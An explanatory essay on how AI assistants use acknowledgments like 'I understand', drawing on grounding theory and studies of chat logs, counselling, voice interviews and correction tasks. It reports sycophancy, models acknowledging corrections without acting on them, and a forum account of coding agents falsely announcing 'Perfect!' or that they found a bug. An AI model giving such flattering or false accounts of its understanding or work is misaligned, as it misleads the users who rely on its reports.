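# When AI Assistants Say "I Understand": Acknowledgment, Sycophancy and False Signs of Comprehension

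## What does saying "I understand" do in a conversation?

"I understand", "Got it" and "I see" are acknowledgments, phrases a listener uses to claim to have understood someone. People use them constantly, and so do AI assistants, the chat programs that companies build on large language models. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found that assistants overuse them.

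A claim to have understood can be false without either party noticing. Suppose Ruth asks Daniel to move Friday's ten o'clock meeting back an hour, and Daniel says "Got it". Ruth means eleven, but Daniel takes "back" to mean earlier and changes the calendar to nine. Neither has said anything odd, so the mistake goes unnoticed until Friday, when Daniel is alone in the meeting room. If he had said "Nine o'clock, then", Ruth would have corrected him at once.

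### Common ground and grounding

Ruth and Daniel have failed to establish common ground, which is what people in a conversation mutually take to be known and agreed. The philosopher Paul Grice introduced the term to the study of language in his 1967 lectures, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. Robert Stalnaker, also a philosopher, gave it an exact analysis. His *Common Ground* (2002) treats common ground, in the simplest case, as common belief. A group commonly believes something when everyone in it believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end.

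Ordinary plans depend on the extra layers, even though they sound pedantic. In *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, the psychologist Susan Brennan describes Don and Michael, who are arranging by email to meet at a restaurant. If Michael doesn't reply, Don may decide to telephone. Michael may well have read the message and be planning to come, but Don cannot treat the plan as settled because he does not know that Michael knows about it.

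Each person in a conversation works from their own estimate of the common ground, which Stalnaker calls the speaker's presuppositions. If two people's presuppositions differ, at least one of them is wrong about the common ground. For example, Ruth presupposes that the meeting is at eleven, Daniel presupposes that it is at nine, and each thinks the other agrees.

In Stalnaker's early work, an assertion adds its content to the common ground, which is what the parties presuppose, unless somebody rejects it. The psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, thought that this rule did too little to ensure understanding. In their example, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may not hear her. He may hear "She's sleeping", or think that Ann means Diane, or that Connie is leaving her husband. He has no reason to object in any of these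 cases, so the absence of an objection is weak evidence that he understood. From then on, Ann and Bob presuppose different things, and later remarks build on the difference.

Their alternative was that people look for positive evidence of understanding. Grounding is the work of establishing that something said has been understood, and Clark and Schaefer set it a modest target. Speaker and listener should both believe that the listener has grasped what the speaker meant "well enough for current purposes". (AI engineers also use "grounding" for tying a model's answers to source documents, which is a separate matter.)

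How well people need to understand each other depends on their "current purposes". Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, point out that the gist is enough for gossip but not for a telephone number. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. The people in a conversation can also have different standards for understanding. A five-year-old learning a game from his father may think he has understood an instruction while his father still has serious doubts and keeps testing him.

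### The kinds of evidence a listener can give

Clark and Schaefer divided every contribution to a conversation into two phases. The speaker first presents an utterance, and the listener then accepts it by giving evidence of having understood it. Clark and Schaefer distinguished five kinds of evidence and ordered them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Kind of evidence | What the listener does | Example |
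|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Goes on listening with no sign of trouble | Steady eye contact |
| Relevant next turn | Starts on whatever ought to come next | "About a hundred miles", in reply to a question about distance |
| Acknowledgment | Nods, or claims to have understood | "Uh huh", "yeah", "I see" |
| Demonstration | Shows what they took the speaker to mean | A paraphrase |
| Display | Repeats the speaker's words verbatim | "F six two", on hearing a book's catalogue number |

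Acknowledgment ranks in the middle as evidence of understanding, though the order is rough and a relevant next turn can reveal far more than a nod. In one of Clark and Schaefer's recorded conversations, a man asks how much Norman "gets off". His companion says "pardon", hears the question again, and replies "oh, only Friday and Monday". With "oh", the companion claims to understand. The rest of the reply lets the man check that claim, which an "uh huh" would not have done. If the companion had said "about six hundred pounds a month", the man would have known at once that his question had been misunderstood.

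People still rely on acknowledgments most of the time. Clark and Schaefer drew on a study of long turns in casual British conversation, in which listeners gave an acknowledgment after a median of nine words. This is largely because speaker and listener try to minimize their combined effort, which Clark and Brennan call the principle of least collaborative effort. The listener has to compose a paraphrase and the speaker has to check it, and for most remarks the risk of error doesn't justify that work.

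Clark and Schaefer observed that listeners generally acknowledge only when they are quite confident they have understood and the speaker is not expecting stronger evidence. A speaker who doubts the acknowledgment can refuse it by asking "Are you really listening?" or "Do you understand?" Their familiar examples are spouses and children who are only half listening.

A listener who has trouble hearing or understanding can ask a question instead. Clark and Schaefer distinguish four states a listener can be in: not noticing that someone spoke, noticing without hearing the words, hearing the words without grasping the meaning, and understanding. A listener who says "Pardon?" is at an early stage. When a man's colleague asks what to do about "this boy" and he replies "Duveen?", he is at a later stage, because he heard the words but wants to know which boy. He is asking a clarifying question, which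 settles what the speaker meant. When listeners ask a follow-up question, such as "Are you happy about the new position?", they take the meaning as understood and want to hear more. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) relays a test for telling the two apart. If a question sounds awkward with "O.K." in front of it, it is probably a clarifying question.

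If no one asks for clarification in time, a misunderstanding can be corrected only after it becomes apparent, and the turn that corrects it is called a repair. In an example from the same recordings, a woman thought a question about who "evaluates" a property was about the surveyor, and the person who had asked it replied, "No, I meant who decides what price it'll go on the market."

### Claiming and showing

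The sociologist Harvey Sacks, who founded conversation analysis, the study of recorded talk, distinguished between claiming to understand and demonstrating it, a sharper division than Clark and Schaefer's scale. Mondada (2011), in *Understanding as an embodied, situated and sequential achievement in interaction*, describes his invented example, in which a woman asks a visitor where he is staying and he answers "Pacific Palisades". If she replies "oh, at the west side of town", she demonstrates that she knows the place, whereas if she replies "oh, Pacific Palisades", she only claims to. A wrong description, such as "oh, in the center of town", would also be useful because the visitor could correct it.

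Sacks therefore treats repetition as weak evidence of understanding, while Clark and Schaefer treat it as strong evidence. These views conflict less than they seem to. Repeating someone's words proves that the listener heard them, which is nearly all the listener has to get right with a catalogue number. With a place name or a request, the listener can hear the words correctly and still misunderstand them. Daniel could have repeated "back an hour" word for word and still booked nine o'clock. A paraphrase helps because it forces the listener to commit to one interpretation.

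Bare acknowledgments, which contain nothing of what the other person said, only claim understanding. Earlier researchers had treated the smallest of them, such as "uh huh" and "yeah", as signals that the listener was attending and following. Emanuel Schegloff, a colleague of Sacks, objected in *Discourse as an Interactional Achievement* that such tokens "at best claim" attention or understanding, and that the claim may be wrong. In his account, listeners most often use them to tell the speaker to go on. Someone else may start talking at the end of almost any sentence in a conversation, so a listener who says only "uh huh" there passes up a full turn, including the chance to ask "what?" or "who?".

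On Schegloff's view, people hear "uh huh" as a sign of understanding because they know a puzzled listener could have asked a question instead, not because convention gives it that meaning. When the listener doesn't ask, the speaker infers that nothing was unclear. This inference is less reliable when the listener is reluctant to ask.

"Uh huh" does show that the listener thinks the speaker hasn't finished, but the listener can be wrong even about that. Schegloff quotes a caller to a radio phone-in who describes a judge growing sick of contracts with deceptive small print and ends with the judge declaring one void. The host says "Mhhm", as though more were coming. The caller has finished, and has to explain that the story might help a woman who rang the programme some weeks before.

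A full "I understand" makes the claim more openly, but it is still a claim. Mondada, following the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, groups "understand" with verbs that name a success, like "win", rather than an activity, like "play". Someone who says they understand is reporting a result, which does not imply that any process of understanding took place. Mondada also observes that people use such statements for other purposes, including leading into a complaint and closing a task.

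Stalnaker's framework lets us specify what an acknowledgment adds to the common ground. He calls an event manifest when everyone present recognises that it has happened and that the others recognise it too, as when the lights go out in a room with two people. Speech is normally manifest in this way. Once Daniel has said "Got it", he and Ruth share the belief that he said so and, if she takes him to be sincere, the belief that he thinks he has understood. It does not follow that they share the belief that the meeting is at eleven. Clark and Schaefer make the same point about the "oh" in the conversation about Norman. It made public that the man thought he had understood, but the questioner still had to accept that he was right.

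### Feigned understanding

Daniel was sincere, but people also acknowledge remarks they know they have not understood. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel described how listeners let an unclear remark pass, expecting later talk to make sense of it. The linguist Alan Firth found the same habit in business telephone calls between people speaking English as a foreign language. This often works, because many obscure remarks turn out not to matter and asking about each one would be tiresome for both sides. It fails when the speaker later relies on a point the listener let pass.

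Listeners sometimes don't correct things they know are false. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "How old is he?" Bob may just give the age, because a correction would interrupt a pleasant exchange for little gain. During the conversation, he accepts that the baby is a boy without believing it. This is one reason Stalnaker separates common ground from common belief, because what people treat as shared may rest on a pretense, even one they both recognise.

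Even from a person, "I understand" is doubtful evidence of understanding. The listener may wrongly believe they have understood, or may be trying to keep the conversation smooth. Acknowledgments are still useful because people stop and ask often enough when they don't understand.

### How much an acknowledgment tells the speaker

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much that restraint matters. Suppose a listener understands 70% of a speaker's requests, so before any reply the speaker should put the probability of understanding at 0.70. Suppose also that the listener says "Got it" after 90% of the requests they understood and 85% of those they misunderstood.

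Out of 1,000 requests, the listener understands 700 and says "Got it" to 630 of them. They misunderstand 300 and say "Got it" to 255. The speaker therefore hears "Got it" 885 times, and on 630 of those occasions the listener has understood:

630 / (630 + 255) ≈ 0.71

Hearing "Got it" raises the probability that the request was understood from 0.70 to 0.71. Not hearing it is more informative and lowers the probability to about 0.61, because 70 of the 115 cases without a "Got it" follow an understood request.

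Now suppose that the speaker waits for an accurate paraphrase, and that one follows 85% of understood requests and 10% of misunderstood ones. (The second figure is above zero because a listener can restate a request correctly and still misjudge what it is for.) The counts are 595 and 30:

595 / (595 + 30) ≈ 0.95

The ratio between the two rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, shows how informative a reply is. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reply carried no information. The ratio for "Got it" is 0.90 to 0.85, or about 1.06, while the ratio for the paraphrase is 8.5.

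The ratio of 1.06 depends on how the listener uses "Got it", so it can change from one listener to another. A more careful listener might say "Got it" after 90% of the requests it understood but only 20% of those it misunderstood, and ask a question the rest of the time. "Got it" from that listener raises the probability of understanding from 0.70 to about 0.91, nearly as much as the paraphrase did. An acknowledgment is informative when the listener rarely gives it after misunderstanding. It is therefore much more useful to know how often an assistant acknowledges requests it has misunderstood than how often it acknowledges requests overall.

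### When the listener is a program

Grounding also depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan compared face-to-face conversation with telephone, email, typed conversation between terminals and other channels to see what each lacks. In speech, a listener can slip in an "okay" at exactly the right moment. When people type, the timing is hard to manage and the "okay" may interrupt, so they have reason to use it less.

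In a typed exchange with an assistant, the user finishes a whole message before the assistant responds, so an "I understand" at the start of the reply cannot be a signal to go on. It only claims understanding. Usually an answer follows directly, and the answer is better evidence because it shows the user how the assistant took the question. The acknowledgment matters more when the user gives a standing instruction, such as to use British spelling from now on, and the assistant replies only "Got it." The user then has nothing to check until the assistant produces some later piece of work.

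The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science suggests that people pretend an artificial agent is a real but unusual one, and try to build common ground with it accordingly. It also notes that chatbots have no life history and don't belong to the communities from which people infer what a stranger is likely to know. A physicist, for example, can't tell from a chatbot's accent or job whether it will follow talk of leptons.

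People may also check for misunderstandings less often when they talk to an AI assistant. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, reviews research from nine fields and cites a finding that people in conversation start to sort out a problem with hearing or understanding about once every 1.4 minutes. Abbaschian also cites a 2016 study in which people did this less often when they knew they were addressing an artificial agent. That result may not apply to today's assistants, because the study predates them and their users correct them readily in some settings. If it does apply, users do less of the checking that makes weak evidence of understanding tolerable between people.

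### How an assistant is made

Developers build an assistant in stages. The first is pretraining, in which they adjust the numerical settings of a very large neural network until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any kind of writing, but it is not yet an assistant. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, as if continuing an exam paper.

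In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good replies written by people or other models. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text it predicts is now a helpful reply, so it picks up the form and manner of helpful replies.

In the next stage, preference optimization, human or AI raters compare alternative replies to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to give replies like the ones they preferred. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices, then adjust the assistant so that its replies score well. A simpler method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly on the pairs of compared replies. The model learns raters' tastes at this stage, which is why explanations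 of sycophancy refer to it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues group supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization together as the training that makes a model follow instructions. They note that people often work out what someone wants before acting, whereas developers train a model to act directly on the command. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as code that must pass a set of tests. After training, a company that deploys the assistant can still steer it with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message.

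## Do assistants acknowledge more than people do?

Two papers led by Omar Shaikh of Stanford University appear to give opposite answers. *Grounding Gaps* had a model write one side of human conversations and found that it acknowledged far less often than people had. *Navigating Rifts* labelled logs of real chats and found that assistants acknowledged too much.

Both findings can be right because they measure different things. The models rarely replied with only an acknowledgment, as people often do, but they could still put one before an answer. There is good evidence that they rarely give an acknowledgment alone, but the evidence that they overuse acknowledgments before answers is weaker than the wording of *Navigating Rifts* suggests.

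### Replacing the expert in human conversations

*Grounding Gaps* drew on three collections of written English conversations. In the first, crowd workers gave each other emotional support. In the second, teachers gave English lessons in a chatroom. In the third, people tried to persuade someone to donate to charity. The expert in each conversation was the supporter, teacher or persuader.

The researchers took 100 conversations from each collection. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and a short instruction, such as to play a therapist, then compared the message it wrote with the human expert's. They never added the model's messages to the conversation, so the model and the expert always responded to the same history.

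The drawback is that nobody ever replied to the model, so an "I see" from it could not prompt anyone to go on.

GPT-4 then sorted the messages into acknowledgments, clarifying questions, follow-up questions and everything else. Each message got one label, for its main act. It counted as an acknowledgment only if acknowledging was its "sole purpose". On conversations that two of the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-4 achieved an average F1 score of 0.89. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.)

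| Setting | Acknowledgments, GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgments, human experts | Agreement on placement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 1.05% of turns | 12.9% | 0.03 |
| Teaching | 5.68% | 16.59% | 0.18 |
| Persuasion | 1.8% | 6.11% | 0.26 |

The paper reports an average shortfall of 83.4%. The rates in the table give shortfalls of 92%, 66% and 71%, for an unweighted average of 76%, which is still a large gap.

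The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. The researchers used it because a model could acknowledge as often as people do and still do so at the wrong moments. They treated the human and the model as two raters, each deciding at every turn whether to acknowledge:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

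A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. Correcting for chance matters a great deal when events are rare. In emotional support, two raters who acknowledged at random, one in 12.9% of turns and the other in 1.05%, would still agree on about 86% of turns, mostly because neither acknowledged.

However, kappa depends on how many acknowledgments GPT-3.5 gave as well as where it placed them. In emotional support, it gave so few that kappa would have been only about 0.13 even if every one had fallen exactly where the human supporter gave one. The actual score of 0.03 therefore largely repeats the finding that acknowledgments were rare. The teaching result is better evidence about placement. Kappa there could have reached about 0.46 but was 0.18, so GPT-3.5 often acknowledged at different points from the teacher.

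People don't agree closely on placement either. The researchers had two therapists or counsellors independently write the next message in each of 50 emotional-support conversations. Their agreement on acknowledgments had a kappa of 0.29. That is well above GPT-3.5's score, but it means there is often no single right moment to say "I see".

GPT-4 behaved much like GPT-3.5 in emotional support, acknowledging in 1.17% of turns. But not all language models had low rates, even by this strict count. A version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that the researchers had put through preference optimization acknowledged in 19.11% of turns. This was more than the human supporters, though the margins of error overlap.

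### Counting in real chat logs

*Navigating Rifts* examined records of actual use rather than simulations. It used 55,344 English conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI models in return for agreeing to share their chats, and another 13,100 from Bing Chat, which also ran on OpenAI models. It compared these with 490 human dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which one crowd worker asks for help with a task such as booking a hotel and another plays the assistant.

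GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, using a broader definition of acknowledgment. A message could count if it included a phrase such as "I see" or repeated part of the request, even if it went straight on to the answer. In the paper's example, a user asks for a story, and the assistant writes "I understand", promises a story and begins to tell it.

By this count, the models "over-generate" acknowledgments and give users a false sense of being understood. The researchers plotted the rates in a chart but did not state the percentages in the text or appendix, so the size of the excess is unclear.

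It is also unclear how accurate GPT-4o-mini's labels are. Three of the researchers checked them against 108 messages labelled by hand, but only four of those messages were acknowledgments. The model's F1 score for acknowledgments was 0.67, and one or two different judgements would have changed that score a lot.

The researchers also gave each message only one label, so a long reply that opens with "I understand" might be labeled either an acknowledgment or an over-response, their term for a reply that contains more than the user reasonably asked for. They classed 45% of the models' turns as over-responses, compared with 5% for the human assistants in MultiWOZ. Some of those over-responses may well have opened with acknowledgments that were not counted.

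Shaikh and colleagues found the excess surprising because the same assistants rarely checked what users meant. The models asked clarifying questions in 2% of their turns and their users did so in 6%, which is the basis for the paper's headline claim that models are three times less likely to clarify. But this compares the models with their users. The human assistants in MultiWOZ, who were doing the same job as the models, also clarified in 2% of their turns.

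Whether 2% is too low depends on how much misunderstanding there was to clear up. Users of the AI assistants repaired or reworded their requests in 23% of their turns, compared with 7% for people talking to a human assistant. The models asked for clarification about as often as human assistants did, even though users had to correct them roughly three times as often. This supports the complaint about clarification better than the headline ratio does, but it isn't conclusive. An open-ended request to a chatbot leaves more room for error than a hotel booking, and Shaikh and colleagues caution that differences between the tasks make direct comparison difficult.

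### Why the results differ

| | *Grounding Gaps* | *Navigating Rifts* |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | A message that only acknowledges | A message that includes an acknowledgment or repeats part of the request |
| Setting | Emotional support, teaching, persuasion | Everyday requests to a chatbot |
| Models | Mainly GPT-3.5 | OpenAI models behind WildChat and Bing Chat |
| Human comparison | What the expert wrote at the same point | Crowd workers playing an assistant in other conversations |
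| Result | Models acknowledge less | Models acknowledge more |

The counting rule probably matters most. In one example from *Grounding Gaps*, a user's friends are upset that the user is leaving for a new job. GPT-3.5 replies "I can understand why that would make you feel down" and then gives advice. The reply includes a claim to understand, but it doesn't count as an acknowledgment under the paper's definition because it does more than acknowledge.

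Some invented numbers show how the same behaviour could produce both results. Suppose that, in 1,000 turns each, people give 130 stand-alone acknowledgments and open another 150 turns with one, while a model gives 10 stand-alone acknowledgments and opens 400 turns with one. If only the stand-alone kind counts, people acknowledge in 13% of turns and the model in 1%. If both kinds count, the figures are 28% for people and 41% for the model.

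The difference in settings would have an effect in the same direction. A supporter often wants the other person to keep talking, but someone who asks a chatbot for a story wants the story, so a reply of only "I see" would be useless. The choice of models looks less important, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had almost the same rate in emotional support and OpenAI's models also produced the chat logs.

The comparisons with people differ in quality. *Grounding Gaps* matched every model message with one a person wrote at the same point in the same conversation. *Navigating Rifts* compared tens of thousands of varied chats with a few hundred dialogues on a narrower set of tasks. People booking hotels may have had little reason to say "I understand".

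The evidence best supports the narrower claim that OpenAI's assistants seldom reply with only an acknowledgment where a person would. Assistants plausibly also acknowledge more than people do if opening phrases count, but a chart without stated rates and a labeller tested on four cases are weak evidence. Neither paper recorded whether the model had understood the messages it acknowledged, so they can't show how often assistants acknowledge requests they have misunderstood.

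### Counsellors and a newer model

A study of counselling tests the narrower claim on a more recent model. Counsellors often give what the profession calls minimal responses, such as "uh-huh" or "that sounds difficult", to show that they are listening and let the client continue. In *When Less Is More*, Qi (2026) selected moments in Chinese, Japanese and English counselling dialogues where a human counsellor had given a minimal response, then asked models to write the counsellor's next reply.

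GPT-5.4, a leading commercial model in April 2026, produced no minimal responses at any of the 584 Chinese and Japanese moments. In Chinese, its replies averaged 132 characters, compared with about five for the counsellors.

Qi then told the model to favour a minimal response while the client was still describing feelings or experiences. The rate rose to 97% in Chinese and 82% in Japanese, so the model was able to write such replies but did not do so unprompted. The experiment is weaker evidence about the model's judgement, because a minimal response was suitable at every moment in the test, and a program that answered "I see" to everything would have scored 100%.

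Qi also counted minimal responses across whole collections of counselling dialogues. They made up 4% to 5% of counsellors' turns in typed conversations in Chinese and Japanese, and 21% in transcripts of face-to-face sessions in English. In four collections generated by language models, Qi found 74 minimal responses among more than 900,000 counsellor turns. The human collections differ too much for any one figure to be treated as the normal human rate. They varied in both language and medium, and Qi suggests that such feedback is more frequent face to face.

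Qi also had two language models grade the replies for quality, using a scoring scheme from earlier research. GPT-5.4's long Chinese replies averaged 2.23 out of 2.25, while the human counsellors' replies averaged 0.46. Yet the same graders rated the long replies far more likely to interrupt the client, giving them 3.62 on a scale from 0 to 5 and the counsellors' replies 0.12. A developer who selected replies by the quality score would reject stand-alone acknowledgments even where a counsellor would use them.

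A study of telephone conversations gives weaker evidence of the same pattern. Maitra, French and von der Wense (2025), in *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction*, had two older open models, Llama 2 and Mistral, continue transcripts from Switchboard, a collection of recorded calls. The models' mix of questions, statements, acknowledgments and other acts differed significantly from people's. Acknowledgments such as "uh-huh" were among the harder acts for the models to predict.

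### A voice interviewer that acknowledged constantly

The results were different for an AI interviewer that people talked to aloud. For *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built the interviewer around a June 2025 voice version of GPT-4o. They gave it an outline of topics and a short instruction to ask one question at a time and build on what people told it. They deliberately did little to refine the instruction so they could see how the model would behave by default.

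Fifteen students at an American university, nearly all undergraduates, each spent 15 to 30 minutes answering the bot's questions about their use of AI tools. A human researcher then asked them about the experience. Two researchers sorted all 428 of the bot's turns into seven categories.

| What the bot did in the turn | Turns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked an open question that moved the outline forward | 128 | 29.9% |
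| Only acknowledged | 116 | 27.1% |
| Asked two or more questions at once | 66 | 15.4% |
| Paraphrased the previous answer | 30 | 7.0% |
| Probed an answer for an example or more detail | 21 | 4.9% |
| Changed the topic as scripted | 15 | 3.5% |
| Other | 52 | 12.1% |

The bot gave nearly four bare acknowledgments for every paraphrase. The number of acknowledgments must be higher than the count shows, because a turn that opened with one and ended in a question was counted as a question. For example, after one student described how companies might use AI to train staff, the bot replied "Those are great examples", agreed at some length that AI could speed up learning, and then asked about the downsides.

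Zhang and colleagues point out that this reply mixes two kinds of approval. It praises the interviewee's examples, which encourages them to go on, and it agrees that AI could speed up learning, which offers them an opinion when the interview is supposed to collect their own. The bot often did both in the same turn.

The bot rarely asked probing questions. The 4.9% figure for these is a minimum, because a probe combined with another question was counted as a multiple question. Still, probes made up only 9% of the turns with a question, while 29% of those turns broke the instruction to ask one question at a time. When the bot asked several at once, students often answered only the first.

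The rate of 27.1% is far higher than GPT-3.5's 1.05% and GPT-5.4's zero, even though all three figures exclude acknowledgments attached to something longer. Speech may be part of the reason. The system had trouble telling a pause from the end of an answer, and several students complained that it interrupted them. A bot that has to respond whenever someone pauses has many more occasions for a brief "that's interesting" than a chatbot that waits for a complete message. The role matters too, because interviewers are supposed to keep people talking. Zhang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

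The researchers also didn't measure how often a human interviewer would have acknowledged in the same conversations, so the study can't establish that 27.1% is too high. The follow-up sessions with a human researcher can't provide that comparison, since they had a different topic and purpose.

The counts should be read with some caution. The two researchers discussed every disagreement until they settled it, but they did not calculate a reliability coefficient, so there is no measure of how consistently they applied the categories. The video-call software also mislabeled much of the bot's speech as the students'. The researchers separated the speakers partly by looking for acknowledgments followed by questions, then checked doubtful turns by hand. The study also covers only one version of one model, so Zhang and colleagues call their percentages a snapshot.

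The students noticed the repetition. "It just kept saying, wow, that's interesting", one recalled. Another pointed to the stock phrase "wow, you really seem to understand". Zhang and colleagues conclude that students took such remarks as a sign that nobody was listening.

Students who praised the bot's listening mentioned its paraphrases instead. One liked how it would repeat an answer "in different ways to make it feel like" it was listening. This matches Clark and Schaefer's ranking of a paraphrase above an acknowledgment, but the evidence is a handful of remarks to a researcher who had helped build the system. Zhang and colleagues did not check whether students who heard more paraphrases felt better understood.

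Some students described answering less fully than they would have for a person, though they did not single out the lack of probing questions. One said, "I just didn't feel the need to delve deeper into all my answers". But the median answer length was almost the same, at 18.4 words with the bot and 18.6 with the human researcher, though the topics differed. Five of the 15 students said they were more comfortable or more willing to share with the bot because they did not feel watched or judged.

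One student who spoke English as a second language liked that the bot "didn't get confused". The student explained that human listeners often look puzzled or impatient when a speaker struggles. The bot showed no such signs, which made it easier to talk to but also meant that the student couldn't tell from its manner whether it had understood.

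## After acknowledging a correction, do models act on it?

Acknowledgments are unusually easy to check when they follow a correction. The user has said what was wrong, the model often says it understands, and its next attempt shows whether it acted on the correction. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used such cases to measure the acknowledgment-behaviour gap, the percentage of replies that acknowledge a correction minus the percentage that act on it.

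The gap between acknowledging a correction and acting on it was small on average. It was clearest in coding, where the models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections but revised their work after only 86.4%.

### Settling on one reading too early

Lin and colleagues at Meta give an invented example of an assistant acknowledging a correction without fully acting on it. A user asks the assistant to polish a memo "for tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and rewrites the memo for executives, with strategic framing and an optimistic tone. The user then explains that the memo is for an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a rollout failed. The assistant acknowledges this and adds the root causes, but it still plays down the failure and leaves the operational details vague.

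The assistant hasn't forgotten the correction, which was short, explicit and recent. It has patched the board memo instead of writing a new one.

Lin and colleagues describe this in terms of Bayesian inference, which treats learning as moving probability between hypotheses as evidence arrives. Here the hypotheses are the possible meanings of "review". Suppose that after the first message an assistant gives the board meeting a probability of 60% and the postmortem 40%. Suppose also that a user who meant the postmortem would send this clarification 50% of the time, and a user who meant the board meeting only 1% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each reading's probability by the chance of seeing the clarification under that reading, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For the board meeting, this gives:

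(0.60 × 0.01) / (0.60 × 0.01 + 0.40 × 0.50) ≈ 0.03

With these invented numbers, the probability that the user meant the board meeting falls from 60% to 3%, so the assistant should start again with the postmortem in mind. But an assistant that had treated the board meeting as certain would have given the postmortem a probability of zero. Zero multiplied by anything is still zero, so no clarification could have led that assistant to the right reading.

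Lin and colleagues call this premature certainty "early posterior collapse". A posterior is the set of probabilities that results from taking the evidence into account. The term fits only loosely, because models do respond to corrections, as the added root causes show. Lin and colleagues also inferred these probabilities from traces of the discarded reading in the finished work, such as a tone meant for executives or a function that still expects the wrong input. They did not look for the probabilities inside a model.

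### Corrections in writing, planning and coding

The main test had 290 tasks. In each, the user's first message was ambiguous, and a later message clarified what the user meant. For example, a coding task might not specify which data structure to use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash did the tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the results, including its own.

Both models did worse when the ambiguous message came first, even though they ended up with equivalent information.

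| How the user gave the information | Success, Pro | Success, Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
| Ambiguity first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Pro scored 7.2 points lower and Flash 9.7 points lower when the ambiguity came first than when the clarification did. An early misreading can't explain the whole drop from the full request, because both models' scores also fell somewhat when the clarification came first. Lin and colleagues note that order can matter for other reasons, such as a bias towards recent messages. But that bias should help when the clarification comes last.

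Two smaller tests bear more closely on their explanation. In one, when models responded directly to ambiguous requests, they asked a clarifying question in 15% of cases and committed to a wrong reading in 42.5%. In the other, Lin and colleagues told the model to discard its earlier assumptions after a clarification, and the judge found no traces of the old reading.

The results varied widely by task type. The first two columns of figures in the table below come from conversations that began with the ambiguity, and the rest come from a separate experiment on acknowledgment.

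| Task | Success | Traces of the old reading | Acknowledged | Revised | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 69.3% | 0.125 | 84.0% | 94.3% | −10.3 |
| Planning | 37.5% | 0.141 | 96.4% | 93.3% | +3.1 |
| Coding | 24.4% | 0.256 | 93.5% | 86.4% | +7.1 |

Coding replies had about twice as many traces of the discarded interpretation as writing replies did. Lin and colleagues suggest that a writer can fix a wrong assumption sentence by sentence, but in a program the assumption spreads into the data formats, the interfaces between parts and the order in which things happen.

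The trace scores are average ratings, not percentages, and a single reply could score 2 or more. If the judge gave only whole numbers, an average of 0.256 means at most about a quarter of the coding replies had any trace of the old reading. Three quarters of the coding replies failed, so most of the failures either had another cause or left traces that the judge missed. Lin and colleagues say traces in the structure of a program are especially hard to measure.

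Because the gap compares two totals, it gives only limits on how many replies acknowledged a correction and then ignored it. In coding, 13.6% of replies did not revise, and at least 7.1% of all replies acknowledged the correction without revising. So when the models failed to act on a correction to their code, they acknowledged it at least half the time.

This makes the acknowledgment weak evidence of a revision, as in the earlier calculation about "Got it". Before reading the reply, a user could expect a revision 86% of the time. An acknowledgment would raise that to 92% at most and could lower it to 85%, depending on how the cases overlap.

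On the writing tasks, the gap between acknowledging a correction and acting on it was negative because the models often revised without mentioning the correction, which does the user no harm. Across all tasks, the gap was +2.5 points for Pro and −3.3 for Flash. Lin and colleagues call the overall gap modest and do not claim that every model has one.

The gap may understate the problem, because "revised" was an easy standard. In another comparison, 90.7% of replies contained a revision after the clarification, but only 43.2% satisfied the request. Some of those failures must be due to the difficulty of the tasks, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure ignored corrections either.

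The study covers two models from one company, both more than a year old when the study appeared, and uses a model as the judge. Lin and colleagues say it needs to be repeated with other models and human judges.

Programmers report similar anecdotes. The forum thread *How to stop cursor from saying "You're absolutely right"?* is about Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. One user describes an agent that announces "Now I can see the issue!", works a little longer, announces it again, and finally says "Perfect!" before choosing a wrong solution and failing to implement it. Another remembers Claude 4 announcing "EUREKA! I found the smoking gun!" when it had not found the bug. People have more reason to post about false announcements than correct ones, so the thread can't show how often these announcements are false.

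### When a request arrives in pieces

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) provides much broader evidence that models commit themselves early, although it doesn't involve acknowledgments. Laban and Hayashi split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message.

One of their examples is a school arithmetic problem. Jay wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it is given the melting rate will answer three hours. Melting removes eight snowballs an hour, so the correct answer is five hours, and the model has to change its first answer to get there.

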